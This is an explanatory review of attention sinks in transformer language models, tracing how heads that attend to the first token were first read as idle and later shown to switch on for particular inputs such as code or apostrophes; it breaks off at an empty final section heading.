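# Attention heads that attend to the first token, and how the view that they do nothing was revised

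## How an attention head works and what attending to the first token means

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text, or token, from the tokens before it. Attention heads are the parts of the model that carry information from one token to another, and a large model contains thousands of them. In most trained models, many heads give most of their attention to the first token, which is usually a marker or a word unrelated to what follows. Researchers at first thought these heads were idle. Later experiments changed that view by showing that some of them become active for particular inputs, that identifiable parts of the network produce the attention pattern, and that removing the pattern from a trained model makes the model perform worse. Understanding this change requires knowing fairly exactly what a head computes, because where a head attends is different from what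 it adds to the model.

### Tokens and the residual stream

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many models also place a fixed marker, the beginning-of-sequence or BOS token, in front of the text. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, and the model then keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each block of the model contains an attention layer, made up of several heads, and an MLP layer, a small network that processes every token separately. Each layer takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it.

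The heads in a layer work independently of each other. Textbooks usually describe their outputs as being stacked and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own matrix and adding each result to the stream. Researchers can therefore measure the size of a single head's contribution, or remove it.

### Queries, keys and values

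A head holds three learned matrices. Applied to the residual vector of token $i$, they produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, typically with 64 or 128 entries. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ give a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. (Some models also build the distance between the two tokens into this score.) The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

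$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

The head averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, which maps it back to the width of the residual stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i$$

Queries and keys determine which tokens contribute and how much, while the value vectors and $W_O$ determine what they contribute. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) similarly distinguishes the attention weights, which specify the contributions, from the attention output, which contains the aggregated information. The familiar plots of attention patterns, in which dark squares mark strong attention, show only the weights $A_{ij}$.

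### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

The exponential function is always positive, and the division makes the weights for each token sum to 1. If all the scores for token $i$ drop by 10, the factor $\exp(-10)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels, so the weights don't change. The weights depend only on differences between scores, so a head cannot lower its total attention by scoring everything low. If ten tokens are available and all are equally irrelevant to token $i$, each gets a weight of 0.1 and the head adds the average of their value vectors.

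A survey of the field, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), calls this constraint a structural vulnerability. It reports a widely discussed explanation based on the constraint, in which the surplus weight collects on particular tokens that act as a reservoir. The constraint follows from arithmetic and holds for every head that uses softmax, but how far training supports the explanation is a separate question.

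Because the attention weights are positive and sum to 1, the vector $r_i$ is a weighted average of value vectors, which limits the ways a head can contribute almost nothing. The average can be close to zero if the value vectors cancel, which would have to happen separately in every context, or if most of the weight falls on tokens with small value vectors. (The output matrix could also suppress the result, but a matrix that did so for every input would prevent the head from ever contributing anything.) Putting most of the weight on small value vectors requires a token that the head can always attend to, and the first token is the obvious candidate.

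### The first token under a causal mask

A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. The causal mask blocks access by adding $-\infty$ to the score of every token after token $i$. This makes their weights exactly zero, so the sums above run only up to $i$.

The causal mask treats positions unequally. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, draws it as a graph in which each token sends information to itself and to every later token. The first token therefore sends to the whole sequence, while the last receives from every token and sends only to itself. Only the first position is open to every token, so it is the only one that can serve as a common place for attention weight that heads cannot use elsewhere.

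The first token can attend only to itself, so its single attention weight is 1 whatever its score, and the head returns the token's own value vector. Each head still adds $W_O v_1$ to the token's residual stream, so Lee's conclusion that attention never updates this token is a little loose. However, the token receives no information from the rest of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats all of the first token's internal states as a function of its own embedding. The state after the first layer depends only on the embedding, and the state after each later layer depends only on the state after the previous one.

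When the first token is always the same BOS marker, its residual vector, key and value vector at each layer are therefore identical for every prompt. A head that gives it the weight $A_{i1}$ receives $A_{i1} v_1$ from it, a fixed vector multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the query of token $i$ and on the competing keys, so the input can change the length of this contribution but not its direction. The same is true of a model without a BOS token, except that $v_1$ depends on which token comes first.

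To address this limitation, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, lifted the mask for the BOS token alone, at one layer and only while the model processed the prompt, so that the token could average over the whole input. With step-by-step prompting in both conditions, Qwen3-VL-8B's mean accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose from 77.26% with the usual mask to 78.62% with the altered one. The gain is modest next to the reported standard deviations of 1.18 and 0.74 points, but the intervention still illustrates that the BOS token is uninformative only because the mask limits what it can attend to.

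### One attention pattern, two outputs

A head might give 0.95 of a token's attention to the first token and spread the remaining 0.05 over other tokens, whose value vectors all have norm (length) 2. The attention pattern alone does not determine how much the head adds.

Suppose first that the first token's value vector has norm 0.1. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so the norm of $r_i$ is at most

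$$0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.195.$$

Now give the first token's value vector norm 2, like the others. Its contribution has length 1.9, and the other tokens can cancel no more than 0.1 of that, so the output has norm of at least

$$0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 2 = 1.8.$$

The second output is more than nine times as large as the first, but a plot of the attention weights would look the same for both. In trained models the first token's value vector is often small, but this has to be measured in each head because it doesn't follow from the attention pattern.

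*One Token Is Enough* (2026), which applies the same inequality to language models of a different type, describes the small-output case as an approximate "no-op": the head's attention weights sum to one, as softmax requires, but its output barely changes the residual stream. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives the limiting case. If the first token's value vector is practically zero, the head's output equals the average over the remaining tokens multiplied by $1 - A_{i1}$, so the weight on the first token controls how much the other tokens contribute. A weight of 0.95 gives a factor of 0.05. For another token that puts a weight of 0.2 on the first, the factor is 0.8, and the same average contributes sixteen times as much.

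When the head's output is large, it adds nearly the same vector, close to $0.95\,W_O v_1$, to every token that attends in this way. Such a head passes on almost nothing about the text, but it changes the residual stream, and later layers may have come to depend on that change, so its attention pattern alone is not enough to call it idle. Norms are also limited evidence, because $W_O$ can stretch some directions and shrink others, and an output of a given length matters less in a residual stream with larger entries.

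### Attention sinks and the sink rate

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many other tokens even though it has little meaning for them. The term describes only this pattern of attention weights, not its cause or use. Sinks can form at other positions, but Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the first is by far the most common.

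To count sinks across a whole model, Gu and colleagues first average the attention that the first token receives in head $h$ of layer $l$ over all $T$ tokens of a text:

$$\alpha^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{l,h}_{i1}$$

The sink rate is the share of heads for which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each,

$$\text{sink rate}_\epsilon = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\left[\alpha^{l,h} > \epsilon\right],$$

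where the bracketed term counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues settle on $\epsilon = 0.3$ and recommend a fixed text length, for example 64 tokens, because the measured rate tends to fall as texts get longer. They concede that no principled way of choosing the threshold exists. It is at least well clear of chance: a head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would give the first token an average of about 0.07 in a text of 64 tokens.

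By this measure, 99.02% of the heads in the base version of LLaMA3-8B have a sink on the first token, compared with 77.00% in the older GPT2-XL. Barbero and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.8 to the LLaMA 3.1 family and find rates of 45.97% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 73.49% for the 70-billion and 78.29% for the 405-billion. A sink rate means very little without its threshold, but the gap between 99% and 46% should not be attributed to the threshold alone, because the two 8-billion-parameter models are neighboring versions and were tested on different prompts.

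The input matters too. Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B random tokens and still measured 91.23%, but with one token repeated throughout the text the rate fell to zero. The averaging formula explains this. If all tokens start out identical, every weighted average of their value vectors is that same value vector, whatever the weights. All positions then go through the layers in the same state as the first, and none stands out. (GPT2-XL, which adds a separate vector for each position, does not meet this condition, and its rate stays at 62.28%.)

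The sink rate uses only attention weights, so both versions of the head in the worked example count as sinks. The average also hides exceptions. A head that gives the first token a weight of 0.95 at 60 of 64 positions and 0 at the other four has an average of about 0.89, which passes either threshold, even if the head performs its function at those four positions.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

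A more direct way to test whether a head matters is to disable it. In zero ablation, the experimenter replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros, runs the model, and compares its loss or task score with that of the intact model. In mean ablation, the replacement is the head's average output over a reference set of texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, separates a head's output into that average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the part that varies.

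Zero ablation and mean ablation differ considerably for heads that attend to a constant token. Suppose the head from the worked example gives 0.95 of its attention to the BOS token on every input. Zero ablation changes $r_i$ by at most 0.195 if the BOS value vector is small and by at least 1.8 if it is large. Mean ablation keeps the full BOS contribution because it is part of the average. Only the contribution from the other tokens, which receive 0.05 of the attention, can differ, so $r_i$ changes by at most 0.2 in both cases. Mean ablation would therefore make both heads look unimportant, although the one with the large value vector supplies a large constant that the rest of the model may need.

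Many researchers prefer mean ablation for this reason. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that if a head mainly adds a fixed bias, setting it to zero can hurt the model badly even though the head's output does not depend on the input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later layers vectors unlike any they normally receive. These are good reasons to use mean ablation when looking for heads that carry information about the text. Zero ablation is the appropriate test of whether a head does anything at all, because adding a fixed bias counts as doing something.

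How much the choice matters depends on the head. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that the model needs for the school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark. The score fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap within the spread of the results, as one would expect of heads whose contribution varies with the problem. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, found larger differences in GPT-2-small, on sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. Averaged over all heads and MLP layers, ablating a single component raised the loss by 0.0584 with zeros and by 0.0405 with means. When they searched for the constant that did the least harm, the increase was only 0.0035. They infer that most of the damage in the usual tests comes from feeding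 misleading values to later layers, and little of it from lost information. (They left the first position untouched throughout, because its output is constant anyway.)

Their comparison also shows which zero-ablation results are reliable. Zero can't do less harm than the best fixed replacement, so if setting a head's output to zero doesn't measurably hurt performance, the model did not need that head's information on those inputs. A large drop in performance is harder to interpret. The model may have needed the information, or only a constant output from the head, or the zero may have disrupted the model because it never occurred in training.

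## The first reading, in which these heads do nothing

Between 2019 and 2021, the researchers who first described this pattern studied attention maps, gradients and vector norms, but did not ablate the heads that showed it. They proposed that a head attends to an empty token when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. This proposal describes what a head does at one token. The evidence was much weaker for the broader claim that a head with this pattern does nothing at all, though that claim is easy to infer from the proposal.

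### Null attention in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. To find out which grammatical relations the heads follow, they computed attention weights for 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token of the sentence, and some heads gave it more than 97%. If the heads had spread their attention evenly, the first token would have received roughly 14% in a sentence of average length (about 28 tokens). Only the lowest layers gave the first token little attention.

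Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and excluded it from the rest of their analysis as uninformative. They wrote that other tokens appeared to attend to the first one "by default when no relevant tokens were found elsewhere in the sequence". They did not test this explanation, and because they computed only attention weights, they did not measure what the heads added to the residual stream.

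Some of their other results support the explanation, although they did not use them as evidence for it. For each head, they calculated how much of the remaining attention came from nouns, verbs, punctuation and so on. If a head gave the first token the same share of attention at every position, these proportions would match how often each part of speech occurs in the texts. They roughly matched in the lowest layers but diverged in higher ones, and for 7 of 16 parts of speech, at least one head drew more than twice the usual proportion of its attention from those words. Such a head must give the first token less attention from some kinds of word than from others.

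Like the sink rate, an average of 97% can hide exceptions. A head that gave the first token a weight of 1 at 97% of positions and 0 at the other 3% would have this average, yet over 10,000 sentences of average length it would attend entirely to other tokens about 8,300 times.

### The separator token in BERT

In the same month, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) reported a similar pattern in a different kind of model. BERT learns by filling in missing words, so it has no causal mask and every token can attend to the whole text. Its input starts with a special token, and a separator token follows each passage.

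Clark and colleagues ran the base version of BERT, which has 144 heads, on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. Each segment contained two paragraphs and two separators, which would together receive about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half. Heads in earlier layers favored the opening token, and heads in the deepest layers favored periods and commas. Clark and colleagues suggested that the model might treat the special tokens differently because they occur in every input and are never masked in training. They found a similar pattern in a second version of BERT, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

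"What Does BERT Look At?" first considers whether the separator token might collect a summary of the passage for other heads to use. This is possible in BERT, but not for the first token in GPT-2, because the causal mask prevents that token from attending to later ones. A token that collects a summary should attend broadly to the passage, but the separators gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other.

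Clark and colleagues' analysis of individual heads suggested another explanation. In head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attended to their verbs. The most-attended word was the correct verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for the best guess based on a fixed distance. Words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. Clark and colleagues therefore speculated that attention to special tokens serves as a kind of no-op "when the attention head's function is not applicable". Even in this early use, the term described only what a specialized head does at words outside its specialty, and the example was one of the most accurate heads they found.

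### What the gradients measured

To test the idea, Clark and colleagues calculated how strongly BERT's loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onward, where attention to the separator becomes high, the loss responded very little to changes in that attention. They concluded that attending more or less to the separator does not substantially change BERT's outputs.

In the notation of the previous section, the head's output is $h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to that output, then

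$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot W_O v_j.$$

The gradient is small if the separator's value vector is short after multiplication by $W_O$, if it points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss, or if the loss hardly depends on this head's output. Each of these fits a no-op, but Clark and colleagues concluded more than their measurement supports. The derivative measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed, which softmax does not allow. The weights must sum to one, so lowering the separator's weight raises the weights on other tokens and increases their contribution.

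The gradients therefore support the view that the separator itself contributes little. They don't show that the amount of attention it receives is unimportant. Under the no-op hypothesis, that amount should matter a lot, because it determines how much the other tokens contribute to the head's output. Gradients also describe only small changes around the model's normal state, whereas an ablation removes the head's whole output.

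### Value norms and the no-op

The next year, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that an attention map leaves out half of the calculation. They proposed measuring the norm of each token's full contribution, $\lVert A_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$. This takes the effect of the output matrix into account. (BERT also adds a constant to each value vector, which their calculation includes.)

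They applied the measure to BERT-base, using 992 of the Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had prepared. The attention weights confirmed the earlier finding, with large shares for the special tokens and punctuation. By the new measure, however, the contributions of these tokens were generally small. Kobayashi and colleagues then compared the weights with the norms of the transformed value vectors, $\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$:

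| Token attended to | Rank correlation between attention weight and norm |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Opening token | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The separator's vector tends to be short where the separator receives a lot of attention, so the high attention weight and the short vector partly cancel. Ordinary tokens show almost no such relationship. Kobayashi and colleagues took this as support for the no-op interpretation, which until then had not explained how a head could attend heavily to a token and still get little from it.

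Their result also explains the small gradients. By the formula above, a gradient can't exceed the product of the norms of $g_i$ and $W_O v_j$, so a short vector keeps it small. The two studies used the same model and nearly the same texts and partly measured the same property, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

The cancellation was clear in most heads, but not all. Across BERT's vocabulary, more frequent words also tended to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and norm), while frequency had almost no relationship with attention weight (0.06). The separator is the 28th most frequent of about 30,000 entries, so its vector may be short partly because it is common.

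Kobayashi and colleagues also examined German-to-English translation models, where the end-of-sentence token received heavy attention and again had a short vector. They used attention to match each English word with its German counterpart. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when they chose the German word with the largest attention weight and 25.0% when they chose the one with the largest contribution.

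The same models allowed a rough check on whether heads with small outputs are less useful. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched the German words with the English word the model had just received as input, heads with larger outputs made fewer errors (a rank correlation of −0.44). When they used the English word the model was about to produce, heads with larger outputs made more errors (0.56). They did not explain the difference. Matching words is only one thing such a head might do, but the result is a reason not to treat the size of a head's output as a measure of its usefulness.

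### Induction heads at rest

Researchers who try to reconstruct a model's algorithms from its parts soon adopted a similar description. Elhage and colleagues, working with small models that had one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, used it for a type of head they named the induction head. Suppose "Dursley" occurs early in a text and the model later reaches its first fragment, "Durs". An induction head attends to the token that followed "Durs" the first time and raises the probability that the same token comes next.

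When the current token has not occurred before, induction heads have nothing to copy. Elhage and colleagues write that the heads then attend to the special token at the start of the text "and do nothing". Elsewhere they call such a token a "default or resting position" and note that its value vector is small. They therefore plotted attention weights multiplied by the norm of the value vector. They credited Kobayashi and colleagues with a similar approach, though their own version leaves out the output matrix. "Do nothing" thus describes only one case of the induction rule, in which the current token is new. On random tokens repeated three times, where earlier occurrences exist, they found the same heads attending to the tokens that the rule predicts.

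Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) formally defined this behavior in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must make that token more likely. From the second repetition onward, every token has an earlier match, so the head always has something to copy. On a short text without repeated tokens, the same head would attend to the start token and appear to do nothing.

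Olsson and colleagues also tested how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, which they defined as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference reflects how much the model benefits from having more to read. In most of their models it rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of the loss) early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. When they removed individual heads from small models without MLP layers, they found that almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not do this for their full-scale models, so the evidence there was correlational. Even so, by 2022 there was direct evidence that a head can attend to an empty token whenever it finds no match and still be among the most important heads in its model.

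### Pruning results

Work on making models smaller also supported the idea that some heads are idle. A month before the two attention studies of 2019, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, reported that they could remove most heads from a translation model's encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. They attached a gate to each head and used a penalty that favored closing as many gates as possible. On an English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference, by only 0.15 points. The heads with specialized roles were the last to be removed.

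Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, instead used an importance score to select heads to remove. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, credit both studies with first raising the idea that transformers may not use all of their heads effectively. They report that both studies found heads could be removed with minor loss of performance.

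Vig and Belinkov connected this finding with the first token. They described the heads that give it more than 97% of their attention as consistent with the evidence that individual heads may have little effect on performance. The suggestion was reasonable, but they did not prune GPT-2, so they could not tell whether these heads are the ones a model can do without. The BERT results give some reason to doubt that they are. Specialized heads survived pruning longest in Voita and colleagues' experiments, and BERT's verb–object head is specialized even though it attends to the separator at most words outside its specialty.

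Pruning also can't show that a head is idle, because other heads may do the same work, or the head may matter only on rare inputs. As Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out, pruning in these studies was static. It removed a head permanently for all inputs, and the result was a single average over the test set. A head that lowers the loss by one nat at one token in a thousand changes that average by only 0.001 nats, which would go unnoticed in most evaluations.

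### From an attention map to an idle head

Put together, these findings suggest an argument that moves from the attention map to a verdict on the head:

1. A head gives most of its attention to a token with little relevant content.
2. On the texts inspected, its output is therefore small.
3. The head does nothing.
4. The attention pattern has no function.

There was good evidence for heavy attention to empty tokens. Two groups had independently found that these tokens received far more attention than an even spread would give them, in models with different architectures and training tasks.

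Evidence from BERT, where Kobayashi and colleagues had measured the separator's contributions, and from the small models of Elhage and colleagues supported the view that these heads produce small outputs. For the first token in GPT-2, Vig and Belinkov had measured only attention weights, so small outputs were inferred by analogy. The analogy was plausible because the causal mask stops the first token from attending to later tokens, so it carries even less information about the text than BERT's separator does. But a token that carries little information can still have a long value vector.

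The inference that a head with small outputs does nothing was much weaker. Averaging a head's behavior over a sample of texts hides the tokens at which it behaves differently, as was already known from the verb–object head and the induction heads. A small output could also matter to later layers, which only an intervention can test. None of these studies had selected heads because they attended to an empty token, set their outputs to zero, and measured the loss. Average attention nevertheless remained in use as a criterion, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues criticize later work that labels heads dormant from their attention weights alone.

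No evidence supported the claim that the pattern has no function. None of these researchers had prevented a model from attending to its empty token to see what would happen. Clark and colleagues' no-op hypothesis even implies that the pattern does have a function, since the separator would be useful to BERT because it contributed so little.

The idea that a head is inactive only on some inputs, which is part of the later view, was therefore already present in 2019. Vig and Belinkov wrote of a default for when there are no relevant tokens, Clark and colleagues of a function that does not apply, and Elhage and colleagues of a search that finds no match. Guo, Pai and colleagues made this idea precise in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024). They defined a head as active on a given token if its contribution to the residual stream is significant, and dormant if it is minimal, then tested the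 idea on a head that responds to computer code but not to encyclopedia articles. Their work corrected the habit of treating inactivity as a fixed property of a head. Earlier researchers had not explicitly claimed that it was fixed, but they had encouraged the habit by reporting averages and pointing to the pruning results. They also had not anticipated that removing the pattern from a trained model could do damage, and they did not explain how training produces it.

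## Heads that switch on for particular inputs

A head that attends to the first token only when nothing else in the text is relevant to it should attend elsewhere on other inputs, and removing it should make the model's predictions worse on those inputs. In 2024 and 2025, researchers described such heads in two large open models. In a smaller model, they found neurons that push a head from one of these states towards the other. These cases show that a head with a strong attention sink can still have a specialized function, but they are too few to show how common such heads are.

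### The active-dormant claim

Guo and colleagues, who call a head active or dormant on a given token according to how much it adds to the residual stream, claim that each state has its own attention pattern:

- In the dormant phase, the head gives most of its attention to the BOS token, adds very little to the residual stream and has little effect on the model's output.
- In the active phase, the head gives most of its attention to relevant tokens in the text, adds a substantial vector and affects the output significantly.

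The head is active on trigger tokens and dormant on all others. The term "trigger tokens" comes from Bigram-Backcopy, a toy task on which they trained small models. They write that this mechanism "often" governs the heads of trained models, so they do not claim it for every head.

The claim combines three measurable properties: where the head attends, how much it adds, and how much the model's output depends on that addition. Guo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any of them, and a head can appear dormant by one measure and active by another. For example, if the BOS token has a long value vector, a head that attends to it looks dormant on an attention map but is active by their definition. A good test therefore needs an ablation as well as an attention map.

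### A head that responds to code

Guo and colleagues looked for such heads in Llama 2-7B, a language model with 1,024 heads. Their main example is head 25 of layer 16, counting from zero. They took their texts from RedPajama, an open reproduction of the Llama training data with separate subsets for Wikipedia articles and GitHub code.

They first plotted the head's attention on three randomly selected samples from each subset. The head attended to the sink on the Wikipedia samples and to other tokens on the GitHub samples. They then set the head's value vectors to zero, which makes its output zero, and measured how the loss changed on sequences from both subsets. The loss rose significantly on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia text. They plot the size of the rise but, in describing the test, don't give a number for it or say how many sequences they used.

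Zero ablation did almost no harm on Wikipedia text, so the model did not depend on this head's information there. The rise on code could reflect lost information, a lost constant or disruption caused by the zero itself. Disruption is still possible despite the lack of harm on Wikipedia text, because the head's normal output there is probably already close to zero, whereas a zero is unusual on code. Replacing the output with its average over code samples would have helped to separate these explanations, but all three imply that the head adds something substantial on code.

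It is less clear what the head responds to. Code from GitHub differs from Wikipedia's prose in its indentation, brackets, repeated names and much else, any of which could be the trigger. The head might also be active at only some tokens of a program, which an average loss would not reveal. Testing it on encyclopedia articles that quote code, or on source files with long prose comments, could help narrow this down.

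Guo and colleagues chose this head because the conditions for its activation are easy to interpret, so it is weak evidence about the typical head. They write that many heads depend on context in a similar way, and their appendix shows two more, both from the same layer. Unlike the first head, Head 28 is more dormant on GitHub code and more active on Wikipedia text, so code does not draw attention away from the sink in every head. Head 20 is dormant on some inputs and active on others, but they saw no difference between the GitHub and Wikipedia subsets.

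### A head that responds to apostrophes

Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that has a much more precise trigger. The head attends very sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same head, gives the example of "I'm", which Gemma splits into "I", an apostrophe and "m". At "m" the head attends to the apostrophe, and at the other tokens it attends to BOS.

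To compare the value vectors, Barbero and colleagues used the text "Hello! I've been well. I hope that you're doing well." The BOS token had the smallest value vector in the text, and the apostrophe had the largest. The head therefore adds little at most tokens and a great deal at "ve" and "re", the two tokens that follow an apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues liken this to an if-else statement in a computer program. In the notation used so far, the rule is

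$$h_i \approx \begin{cases} W_O\, v_{\text{apostrophe}} & \text{if token } i-1 \text{ is an apostrophe,} \\ W_O\, v_{\text{BOS}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the second vector is small.

Because the head is in the first layer, each token's residual vector still depends only on the token itself. Gemma builds positions into the queries and keys, not the value vectors, so every apostrophe has the same value vector in this head. The head therefore adds nearly the same vector each time it is active, and that vector indicates only that an apostrophe came just before. Later layers could use this to distinguish the "m" in "I'm" from a stand-alone letter, but we can't tell from the attention pattern whether they do.

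The head has to respond to both a token's identity and its position. Gemma's rotary position encoding makes this possible by dividing each query and key into pairs of entries and rotating every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The pairs rotate at different speeds. The fastest turns by about one radian per token, so a query and a key that line up at a distance of one no longer line up at a distance of two. The slowest takes about 10,000 tokens to turn by the same angle, so distance barely affects it.

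*Round and Round We Go!* found that this head's keys use both ends of the frequency range. It interprets the fast pairs as detecting an apostrophe in the previous position, and a band of slow pairs as keeping attention on BOS when no apostrophe is there. Slow pairs suit this default because the BOS token can be any distance away.

The default becomes less reliable as the text gets longer. Suppose that $n$ irrelevant tokens all have the same score and that the score of the BOS token is higher by $g$. Its attention weight is then

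$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n}.$$

A weight of 0.95 requires a lead of about 5.9 when there are 20 irrelevant tokens. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the same lead gives a weight of only 0.28, and a weight of 0.95 requires a lead of about 9.9. Barbero and colleagues therefore limit their description of the two modes to inputs like those in the model's training data, and expect the attention to disperse as texts grow longer. *Round and Round We Go!* also proves, for the simplified case of a single rotating pair, that a head cannot keep its attention concentrated on a chosen token once the text is long enough.

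Guo and colleagues measured the Llama 2 code head's effect on the loss, but could describe its trigger only as a type of text. The trigger for Gemma's apostrophe head is exact enough to predict the head's state at each token. Barbero and colleagues support their account with attention weights and value norms rather than an ablation, so they showed that the head adds more after an apostrophe, but not how much the model's predictions depend on it.

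### How a head moves from one state to the other

In a head with a small value vector on the first token, the activity at token $i$ depends mainly on the share of attention that goes to the other tokens, $1 - A_{i1}$. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* rewrites this share in a form that makes the switch easier to understand. Let $\ell_i$ combine the scores of all tokens except the first:

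$$\ell_i = \log \sum_{j=2}^{i} \exp(s_{ij}).$$

The softmax formula then gives

$$1 - A_{i1} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(s_{i1} - \ell_i)}.$$

This is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The other tokens share about 5% of the attention when the first token's score is 3 above $\ell_i$, and about 95% when it is 3 below. A drop of 6 in $s_{i1} - \ell_i$ is therefore enough to turn an almost inactive head into an almost fully active one, and anything that changes this difference can switch the head on or off.

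One way to change it is to raise $\ell_i$, which happens when the text contains a token whose key matches the current query well, as with the apostrophe head. A head can also become active or dormant because $s_{i1}$ changes. The key of a fixed BOS token does not depend on the prompt, so apart from any effect of distance, $s_{i1}$ can change only through the current token's query, which depends on what earlier layers have added to that token's residual stream.

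Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found individual neurons that change the query in this way. An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each computes a single number, its activation, from the token's residual vector, and adds a fixed output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. When a later head forms its query, the matrix $W_Q$ also acts on this addition. To find neurons that might control a given head, Gurnee and colleagues scaled each output vector to length 1 and calculated

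$$w_{\text{out}}^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top}\, k_{\text{BOS}}.$$

A positive value suggests that the neuron increases the head's attention to the BOS token, and a negative value suggests that it decreases that attention. Neurons with these effects are called attention deactivation neurons and attention activation neurons, respectively.

The calculation is only a guide, because a vector added to the query changes the scores of all tokens, and attention to BOS increases only if its score rises relative to $\ell_i$. The model also rescales the residual vector before the head receives it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the effect with path ablation. They removed a neuron's contribution from the input to one head at the current token, while the rest of the model still received it. This isolates the neuron's direct effect on that head.

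They ran the test on a model with the GPT2-medium architecture. They chose tokens at random from the second half of the context, because short contexts could distort the result. For head 0 of layer 5, they selected the layer-4 neuron with the highest score. When the neuron's activation was positive, removing its contribution lowered the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of its output. Stronger activations suppressed the head more. Their appendix has five more examples.

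More attention to BOS reduces a head's output only if the BOS token contributes little. In the median head of this model, $W_O v_{\text{BOS}}$ was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If such a head gives 0.95 of its attention to BOS and the rest to tokens with vectors of average length, its output is at most about a tenth as long as one of those vectors. Some heads could still have much longer BOS vectors, and a neuron that raised attention to BOS would not switch those heads off.

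The path ablation is the most direct evidence that something inside the network can reduce a head's activity. It does not identify the inputs that activate the neuron, which remain unknown. It also measures the head's attention and output, not the model's predictions. The model was small by current standards, with a few hundred million parameters.

Several months before Guo and colleagues published their claim, Gurnee and colleagues proposed that attention to BOS deactivates a head. The two accounts are compatible, although Guo and colleagues present theirs as a different explanation. Their active-dormant claim describes the states of a head, and a deactivation neuron is one way to move the head between them.

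### Heads as selectively used experts

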